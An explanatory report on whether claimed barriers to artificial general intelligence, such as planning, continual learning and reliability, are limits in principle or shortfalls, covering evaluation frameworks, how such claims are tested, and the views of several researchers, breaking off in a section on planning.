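# Testing the claimed barriers to artificial general intelligence

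## What counts as a barrier to general AI, and how a claim about one is tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do most of the cognitive work people can do. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it. Their current systems match or beat specialists on examinations in law, chemistry and other subjects, yet fail at some basic tasks, a pattern that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, calls "jagged". Researchers have used such failures to list what they think is missing, including planning, reliability over long stretches of work, learning on the job and original discovery. Some expect bigger models and more training to close these gaps. Others think at least one gap will remain until somebody invents a different kind of system.

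### The systems under test

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next in the training text more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so anything else the model needs for a task has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

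A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers, largely through training that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called a scaffold, runs the commands in that text, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again. Some scaffolds also keep notes for when the window fills up.

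### What "general" means

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that rival the human brain and could do nearly any job that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, coined the term independently in 2001. It now has several meanings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses it for systems that can automate most cognitive labour. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This definition deliberately leaves out specialised job skills. The paper also rejects profit as a measure (OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly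 considered a figure of $100 billion), because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions.

Whether a weakness counts as a barrier depends on which definition of general AI is used. A system with no musical judgment would fall short of the Hendrycks definition, which includes that ability, but could still automate most office work. A system with a capable adult's general abilities but no professional knowledge would meet the Hendrycks definition but could not automate most office work.

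### Barriers and shortfalls

Someone who calls a weakness a barrier in principle is predicting that more scale, data or training of the present kind will not remove it. A shortfall is a weakness that shrinks as present methods improve. Current models fail the test in both cases, so a single result cannot distinguish a barrier from a shortfall. Researchers therefore give the same test to successive models and see whether the score improves.

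Even then, the series can be misread. A flat line may only mean that developers were working on other things. A rising line may reflect a change of method, and people can disagree about whether the new method is "of the present kind". For example, someone who predicted in 2023 that text prediction alone would never solve a certain class of problem could say that reasoning models proved them right, while an opponent could say that reasoning models are the same networks with more training. Anyone who claims that a barrier exists therefore has to specify which method it applies to.

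### Three lists of what is missing

*Understanding AI Trajectories* (2025), written for AISI by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identifies eight limitations from expert interviews, a literature review and an internal workshop. It groups them into weak performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and a low capacity for original insight. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a shorter post for general readers, describes six of the eight and the evidence that would show progress on each.

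| Limitation | Why it would hold back automation | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Without an easy check on answers, developers lack a dependable reward for training | Officially judged wins in contests that no program can grade, such as some essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Much work means staying on course for days or weeks | Success on longer tasks, in software and beyond it |
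| Complex environments | Workers deal with other people, obstacles and competing priorities | Field tests, such as putting a model in charge of a vending machine |
| Reliability | Errors deter use where stakes are high, and they compound over many steps | Better scores on long reasoning problems and on tests for invented facts |
| Adaptability | A newcomer to a job must absorb a lot of context | Models that update their own weights, outside laboratory demonstrations |
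| Original insight | Much work, AI research included, benefits from new ideas | More AI hypotheses that hold up, and papers in leading journals |

AISI wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future, so it mostly interviewed people who expect the scaling of language models to be enough for AGI. It warns that the resulting list does not represent the full range of expert opinion. The list contains obstacles acknowledged by people who expect success, so it could omit worries that only sceptics hold, and an obstacle on it is not necessarily a barrier in principle. Even in this group, some interviewees thought AGI impossible without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended.

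AISI's list mostly covers kinds of work, while Hendrycks and colleagues start from kinds of mental ability. The 33 authors are an unusually mixed group that includes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models. They take the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built by finding which skills tend to be correlated in a century of test results. They divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and split these into narrower skills with example questions. A score of 100% would mean AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

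Some abilities contributed much more than others to the rise between the two models. On-the-spot reasoning, which means handling problems that learned habits cannot solve, rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10, as would be expected of a shortfall. Long-term memory storage scored zero in both models, which fits either a barrier or a neglected shortfall, and two models are too few to tell which.

Equal weighting has drawn an objection from Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*. Abilities depend on one another, and some sit upstream of the rest: a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. The OECD, which rates AI on nine capability scales of its own, likewise observes that most human tasks draw on several interrelated capabilities. Reynolds proposes to set the weight *w* of each ability by the formula

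*w* = λ*g* + (1 − λ)*s*

where *g* is how closely the ability tracks general intelligence in human test-takers, *s* is a judgment of how far other abilities depend on it, and λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so that the human data count for more. Both *g* and *s* are scaled to sum to 1 over the ten abilities. He offers one illustrative set of weights, which the last column shows beside the published scores.

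| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) | Weight in Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
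| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| Total with equal weights | 27% | 57% | |
| Total with the weights in Reynolds | about 30% | about 64% | |

Reynolds's new weights raise GPT-5's total, which is awkward for his argument. They also give memory storage, his leading example of a crippling gap, less than the original 10%. The problem is adding up the scores at all, because in any weighted sum high scores elsewhere can make up for a zero. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, both models would score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a 90% total and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They also recommend publishing the total with the full profile of scores, which is the useful part for a question about barriers.

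Burnell and colleagues, in the DeepMind paper, do not combine scores into a total. They name eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Executive functions include planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues put under reasoning and count for 1 point in 100. Burnell and colleagues would compare each system with the distribution of human scores on each faculty. So far they have published only profiles of imaginary systems, because good tests do not yet exist for many of the faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing (learning, metacognition,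 attention, executive functions and social cognition).

### From a claim to a test

Operationalising a claim means turning it into a task, a score and a threshold that others can check. For example, "Language models cannot plan" is less clear than it sounds because it doesn't specify any of these.

Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as devising a sequence of actions to reach a specific goal. Under that definition, the claim that language models cannot plan literally means that no model can produce a valid plan except by luck, and a single well-controlled run of successes would refute it. Few people who make the claim mean this, and others may mean that models fail on problems unlike their training data, or beyond a certain number of steps, or without a separate program to search for plans and check them. Different observations would refute each version, so each needs its own test. People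 who make the claim also have to specify what counts as the model, because if an agent writes a search program, runs it and reports the answer, a defender of the claim can say that the program did the planning.

The test then needs a task that isolates the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of planning a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so the trip works only if a day of travel counts for both cities. Reykjavik then takes days 1 to 7, London 7 to 10 and Bucharest 10 to 14. A model that misses this convention will fail even if it plans well. A model could also pass by luck, because there are only six possible orders for three cities, and one of them works. A better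 test would state every rule, use longer plans and have software simulate each plan to check whether it reaches the goal.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Burnell and colleagues want to compare the AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Planning tests can also use a software baseline. A classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions, can prove that a puzzle has a solution and find the shortest one. But this is too strict a standard for AGI, because most people would not meet it either.

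The problems must also be new to the model. Language models train on much of the public internet, so a well-known puzzle and its solution may both be in the training data, which is called contamination. Test-makers can keep their problems private or generate new ones for each run. They can also reword a familiar puzzle without changing its structure, which directly tests the version of the claim about problems unlike the training data.

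Finally, both sides should agree on the threshold before they see a result. For example, if a model solves 60% of puzzles of a given length and gets five independent attempts at each, it will pass about 99% of the time if one success is enough (1 − 0.4⁵), but only about 8% of the time if all five attempts must succeed (0.6⁵). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, pairs abilities with an indicator to watch and a statement of what progress on it would signal. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named milestones that would change their minds. One asked for a system that could "generate 10,000 lines of code and they are all correct", which is nearly specific enough to be a test. Another wanted to see a tenfold uplift to AI researchers, which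 would need a specified measure of uplift before it could be tested.

### How results mislead

A model can fail a planning test for reasons unrelated to planning. It may write a correct plan in a notation that the checking program does not accept. It may also reach its output limit. If a puzzle takes 1,000 moves and each move takes 10 tokens to write, a model limited to 8,000 tokens will fail however well it plans. How a model receives text can also cause errors. Models have struggled to count the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive tokens instead of letters, and Burnell and colleagues classify this kind of error as a failure of perception. Finally, the same model can give very different answers to the same question, so one run per puzzle is not enough.

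When an agent fails a test, a common suspected cause is the scaffold, the software around the model. A scaffold that drops early results from the context window will make a capable model look forgetful. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often do not disclose the parts and users never use the model alone. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its software, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. The cleanest way to check whether a claimed barrier lies in the model is to run the same model in several scaffolds. Reading the record of what the model did also helps, since a score usually shows only that a model failed and not where it went wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from a test that places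 models in unfamiliar environments.

Passing scores can also mislead. Besides contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues warn about companies training models on material very close to a known test. This can raise the score without improving the wider ability, so they advise rephrasing the questions or using similar but distinct ones. Reynolds adds a check that compares scores over time. If a model scores 70% in one session and 30% on similar problems a day later, the first score probably depended on material in the context window, because the model's weights did not change overnight.

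Workarounds are harder to judge, and the two frameworks treat them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as keeping everything in a huge context window because it cannot store memories, and they still count the weakness. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. Part of this disagreement can be tested, because Hendrycks and colleagues predict that the context-window workaround will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A test can extend the task until the workaround fails or the system finishes the work.

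Tests also differ from jobs. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cautions that the evaluation it discusses used precisely specified, self-contained digital tasks, while real work often involves more ambiguity and repeated revision. The travel puzzle has the same limit, because it includes nearly every constraint at the start, while a travel agent has to learn them from the customer.

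## Three views of what stands between current AI and general AI

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same model failure. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Yarrow Bouchard think that language models lack something that more scale and training will not provide. Adam Khoja, like others who extrapolate from rising test scores, expects most of the remaining weaknesses to shrink as earlier ones did. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that the main missing piece is learning on the job, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to reliability. Most of these arguments date from 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and several of these people have commented on the improvement.

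### Barriers in principle

LeCun said in May 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for work on neural networks that underlies much of computer vision. After 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he left to start AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build a different kind of AI.

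LeCun argues that text is easy to predict because tokens come from a fixed list, so a network can cover every possible next one. Nobody can list every possible next second of a video, and much of its detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant. He therefore doubts that the success of text prediction will carry over to the physical world. He also thinks that text contains too little information about that world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in Paris, describes his argument that watching the world teaches a child more about it than all the text online teaches the largest chatbot.

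LeCun's alternative is a world model, which he defined in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Given the current state of the world *s* and an imagined action *a*, a world model *f* predicts the next state *s*′:

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

The system plans by applying *f* repeatedly to imagined series of actions and picking one whose predicted outcome meets the goal. LeCun complained in the lecture that almost no current agent can predict the effects of its actions, which he thinks leads to bad and possibly dangerous decisions. He has also argued that small errors build up as a model generates one token after another.

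As evidence, LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive with some hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do the housework. He called language models "completely useless" for video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

LeCun has not revised this view. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics but attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He still expected the next breakthrough to come from world models. He is cautious about the timing, and said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path.

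A system could meet AISI's definition of AGI without driving a car. But LeCun's complaint about agents also applies to software, because an agent that edits code needs to anticipate what its edits will do. Coding agents improved sharply in late 2025 without the architecture he says they need, which is evidence against his complaint. He can reply, as he did in Seoul, that code is unusually predictable. Work that is neither physical nor predictable, such as running a business, would be a better test of his claim.

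Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, worries about how AI handles problems that differ from its training data. In Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview from about the end of 2024, he described an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so training had never rewarded the networks for writing a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation (filling in between examples) and bad at extrapolation (going beyond them).

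He thinks today's far larger networks have the same fault. His examples include river-crossing puzzles, for which models gave answers that looked like the usual solution but contained absurd steps. He also attributes the models' unreliability to this fault. If a model has learned how people use words but not the abstract ideas behind them, it cannot dependably follow an instruction such as "don't make things up". His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with classical programs that follow explicit rules.

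In 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Big Think summarised the wall as planning, reasoning, reliability, an understanding of how the world works and the ability to tell fact from misinformation. Around the same time, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that newer models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. A falling error count can't refute his claim about the cause of the errors unless he also says which errors should remain.

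He first proposed one such test in 2014. An AI would watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did, or why a line was funny, as reliably as an average viewer.

Marcus still held his thesis in February 2025, when he wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed. His opinion of the products changed in 2026. In April he wrote *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code showed that its scaffold included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, built largely from if-then rules. Marcus took this as vindication and wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

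The leak shows that the rules were there, but not how much they contributed. Claude Code had already been available for most of 2025 when its reputation changed that winter, and Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change to a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Running old and new models in the same scaffold would separate the two explanations. Marcus's position has also become harder to test. In a post on X, he counted code interpreters and scaffolds among the symbolic tools that his 2022 essay had called for. Nearly every agent is neurosymbolic by that standard, so his forecast no longer conflicts with what AI companies are building.

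A proof of the Riemann hypothesis further challenged Marcus's view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not change his thesis. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine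 and business have nothing comparable. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Wiblin notes that it was an ordinary language model working without mathematical software. This counts against part of the explanation above, because it shows that formal tools are not always necessary for new mathematics. It is still unclear whether the same success will spread to fields without clear proofs, and Marcus and his opponents predict different outcomes there.

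Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a broader claim in a post of 22 November 2025, one of many posts on AGI listed on Bouchard's author page. She named six problems in basic research that must be solved before AGI is possible:

- Hierarchical planning, or handling tasks made of smaller tasks. Making a sandwich includes fetching bread, which includes crossing the kitchen without stepping on the cat.
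- Continual learning.
- Learning from video, which has no natural units like words.
- Data efficiency. DeepMind's program AlphaStar needed 971,000 recorded human games and then 60,000 years of simulated practice to reach the top level of the video game StarCraft II.
- Generalisation to things that are rare or absent in the training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher, builds his definition of intelligence around a similar idea.
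- Reliability, which for some jobs means being right 99.999% of the time.

Bouchard wrote that language models had made no progress on any of these. She thought AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years and saw no basis for estimating when it might arrive after that. In October 2026 she was still publishing criticism of the research behind fears of superhuman AI.

"No progress" is a much stronger claim than "not solved", and it was already doubtful for some of Bouchard's six problems. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, had improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Bouchard would probably not accept this evidence. She thinks question-and-answer tests are uninformative, and that it is a mistake to measure these abilities before researchers understand them better. She prefers to judge progress by reading the research. That protects her from misleading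 scores, but people who read the same research and disagree have no agreed way to find out who is right. Her claim has held up better for continual learning, since the same tests showed no gain in storing new memories.

A barrier in principle need not mean a long wait. In 2018 only a handful of papers discussed language models of the present kind, and seven years later these models could earn gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If LeCun is right about world models, they might take decades to develop or advance as quickly as language models did.

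### Shortfalls on a steady trend

The simplest argument against barriers is that people have predicted them before and they have not appeared. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made this argument in July 2026. He recalls that in late 2025 many people in the industry thought AI could not do significant jobs without a major redesign, such as one that made it a hundred times more reliable or let it learn continually. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dismissed agents as "slop" that October and thought they would take a decade to work. By December agents could carry out large software projects on their own, and Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

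As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or world models in the meantime. Companies had used more data and computing power and trained their models further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. The chance of a mistake at each step then fell far enough for models to complete long chains of steps. If he is right, models could do this kind of work without advances in either area.

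One measure of the trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of 40 tests. Scores on the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and then rose two to three times faster. Wiblin adds that other analyses of the data show less acceleration, but none shows a slowdown in late 2025. AISI made a similar extrapolation from the length of software tasks that agents can complete. That length was then doubling about every seven months, which implied that agents would complete month-long tasks by 2030 with a 50% success rate. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months.

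Bouchard, following the physicist David Deutsch, objects that extending a trend without a theory of what causes it is no better than magic. At least a partial theory exists. Larger models trained on more data predict text better, and reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks that a program can check. But this theory gives less reason to expect fast progress on tasks that are hard to check. Wiblin says the best single predictor of fast progress is how much feedback a task provides, and most jobs provide little. The effects of a manager's decision may take months to appear, and even then nobody may know whether it was right. He calls this the strongest argument against near-term AGI. Models are improving at such messy work too, but he knows of no test that shows whether the gap between their performance on it and on tidy tasks is narrowing or widening.

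*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) goes through the ten abilities in the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Khoja co-authored, to identify what is missing. Khoja and Hiscott sort the necessary advances into three sizes. Business-as-usual research is the steady improvement that companies already make. A standard breakthrough is as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift is as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They expect business-as-usual research to close every gap except one.

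| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance expected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8% (May 2024) to 70.8% (August 2025); people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Intuitive physics | The best models did slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Business as usual, with less confidence |
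| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text | Business as usual, mainly in perception |
| Working memory | On a test of remembering spatial layouts, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below people | Business as usual |
| Invented facts | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of questions on one test; Anthropic's models did so far less often | Business as usual |
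| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the largest AI companies | Business as usual |
| Speed | GPT-5 was faster than people at text and mathematics, but slower at some visual, audio and computer tasks | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

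The analysis is most convincing where it explains why models fail. Models solve many visual puzzles once somebody describes them in words, which suggests that they can reason about the puzzles but see them badly. An engineer also found that models did much worse when a puzzle was enlarged without changing its logic, a difference a person would barely notice. These findings point to a problem of perception rather than reasoning, and models were improving at perception. The analysis is weakest on intuitive physics, the ability LeCun cares about most. Scores there are near chance and show no trend to extrapolate, so Khoja and Hiscott rely on the expectation that general progress will raise them too.

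Khoja and Hiscott are also closer to Patel than their title suggests. Both sides think continual learning needs a real advance, and they differ mostly on its size. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in August 2025 that ideas close to existing ones might be enough, such as updating a model's weights while it works through a long context.

### One or two missing pieces

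Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached his view partly by trying to use their products for work. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help with editing and other tasks after recording. He found it hard to get the models to do ordinary human work, and he blames this for the slow uptake of AI in large companies, which some people attribute to cautious management.

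He thinks the difficulty is that a model does not get better at a job by doing it. A new human editor may be worse than a model on the first day, but after six months of hearing what the boss dislikes and noticing what works with the audience, the editor is far more useful. The model starts each session with the same weights. Its user can write longer instructions, but much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down. If he is right, a model could pass every single-task test and still be unable to replace a worker.

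In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel turned this into a dilemma for AI companies, which were paying suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using Excel or a web browser. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, the practice is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. The argument is a little too simple, because practice on many programs could itself teach a model how to pick up new ones. Companies can also profit from teaching a common skill once and selling it to millions of users, even if better learners are on the way.

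Prominent people in the industry have agreed with him about the gap. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, did so on the podcast in November 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously, according to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*.

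The agents of late 2025 count against Patel's view only if he meant that models could not do valuable work without continual learning. They show that a model can complete a large, well-specified project without prior experience of it. One of Wiblin's cautions about tests of such projects supports Patel. The human experts who set the time for each task are usually new to the software, and someone who works with it every day might need as little as a tenth of that time. The comparison therefore leaves out familiarity with the software, which is the kind of advantage Patel thinks matters most.

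Patel has kept his diagnosis but now focuses on what happens once the problem is solved. In the December essay, quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected companies to release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. By August 2026 he was forecasting its consequences in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026), including trouble for safety rules that assume training ends before a model goes into use.

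Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, start with what happens when people try to use a capable system, and distinguish its capability from its reliability. Capability is what a system can do, usually measured as an average success rate. Reliability is whether it does the task consistently, including under slightly different conditions, and whether its failures are predictable. A shopping agent that orders the right item nine times out of ten would score well on a test, but few people would give it their credit card. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the methods that raise average scores do not automatically remove the remaining failures, so capability can improve much faster than usefulness.

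An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR, which runs the best-known measurements of task length. Among tasks where agents succeed half the time overall, they complete about a third every time, a third on some attempts and a third never. Repeated attempts help with the second group if somebody can recognise a success, but they don't help with the third, so a company would still need people for those tasks.

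In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor place this gap within a larger argument that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and demand proof of safety where mistakes have serious consequences. They fit awkwardly into a debate about barriers to AGI because they don't consider it a useful milestone, since they think no capability threshold would cause sudden change. Their claim about reliability can still be tested without the rest of the argument, and they have since worked with Princeton colleagues to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

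Sutskever raised the same concern in 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI. Patel asked him what the most likely reason would be if language models turned out to have disappointing economic value. Sutskever answered that it would be reliability, though he didn't expect that outcome.

### What surveys of researchers show

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the most frequently cited survey on this question in March 2025, as part of a report on the future of AI research. AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, most of whom worked in universities, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

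This figure, which sceptics often cite, supports them less than it seems to. LeCun would answer "very unlikely", but so could Patel, who thinks continual learning is missing, and Khoja, who expects AGI within years but thinks it needs one breakthrough. The answer means only that scaling up current approaches is very unlikely to be enough. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether reasoning models, then a few months old, counted as a current approach. The survey came before the agents that changed Karpathy's mind, so it can't show what researchers think now.

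Forecasting surveys collect estimates of when AGI will arrive, but a date alone doesn't show whether an expert expects present methods to succeed or a new one to replace them. The estimates also vary greatly with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey that Bouchard highlighted, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. These two milestones should be nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that respondents did not have firm views about either. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began publishing expert forecasts in 2025.

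### What each view predicts

For each claimed barrier, the table gives the result to expect if each view is right. Few people who hold these views have made forecasts this specific, so most entries are inferences from their arguments. Results are most useful for choosing between the views where the expected results differ.

| Claimed barrier | Barriers in principle (LeCun, Marcus, Bouchard) | Shortfalls (the trend argument, Khoja) | Missing pieces (Patel on learning, Narayanan and Kapoor on reliability) |
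|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Models keep failing at new or deeply nested plans unless another program does the planning | Each generation solves longer and less familiar plans | Average success rises, but some failures persist on plans of a kind the model can solve |
| Long error-free work | Errors build up and keep flawless runs short | Errors per step fall, and flawless runs grow much longer | Runs grow longer, but more slowly than average scores suggest |
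| Length of tasks | Growth stalls, or stays within software and similar fields | Growth continues and spreads to other fields | Growth continues on self-contained tasks, but not on jobs that need months of context |
| Reliability | Odd, unpredictable errors remain without symbolic parts or world models | Errors become rare as capability rises | Reliability improves more slowly than capability |
| Learning on the job | Present methods cannot provide it | One breakthrough of ordinary size provides it within a few years | Early versions appear in 2026, and the human level takes five to ten years more |
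| Unfamiliar problems | Scores collapse as problems move away from the training data | Scores approach the human level, helped by better perception | Models do well on skills they have practised and need new training for others |
| The physical world | Language models stay near chance on new physical situations, while world models improve | Ordinary development lifts scores well above chance | No distinctive prediction |
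| Original discovery | Discoveries stay within mathematics and other fields with formal checks, and need expert guidance | Discoveries spread to other sciences and need less guidance | Models contribute single results, but do not build up expertise over a research programme |
| Work that no automatic test can grade | Models stay well behind experienced people | Models improve steadily, though perhaps later than on checkable work | Models produce good single pieces of work, but people must still supervise and correct them |

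## Whether language models can plan

Until 2024, language models failed at planning (finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal) even on small puzzles, and some researchers thought this was a barrier in principle. Reasoning models have since caught up with specialised planning programs on much larger puzzles. It is less clear how well they plan in real tasks, partly because few tests separate planning from everything else an agent has to do.

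### What a planning problem looks like

Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file sets out the kinds of object, the facts that can hold about them and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before anyone can take it) and effects (facts that it changes). A task file then lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London. It needs three actions:

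| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load a package | The package and the truck are in the same city | The package is in the truck and no longer in the city |
| Drive to another city | A road connects the truck's city to the other one | The truck is in the new city and no longer in the old one |
| Unload a package | The package is in the truck | The package is in the truck's city and no longer in the truck |

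If the truck and the package both start in Paris, the plan is to load the package, drive, and unload it. Driving first would not work, because the package would not be in the truck to unload. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. A program can check this by simulating the plan.

Planning problems get harder when actions interfere with each other. In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, a robot hand moves one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the hand starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off before it can move B onto C. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 501 for five blocks to nearly 59 million for ten. Classical planners avoid examining them all by estimating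 how far each state is from the goal and exploring the most promising ones first.

### Kambhampati's claim

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is closely associated with the claim that language models cannot plan. He and his colleagues think ordinary language models work by producing text that resembles their training data, which they call "approximate retrieval". Such text can look like a plan without being a valid one. They recommend having a model propose plans and a separate program check them.

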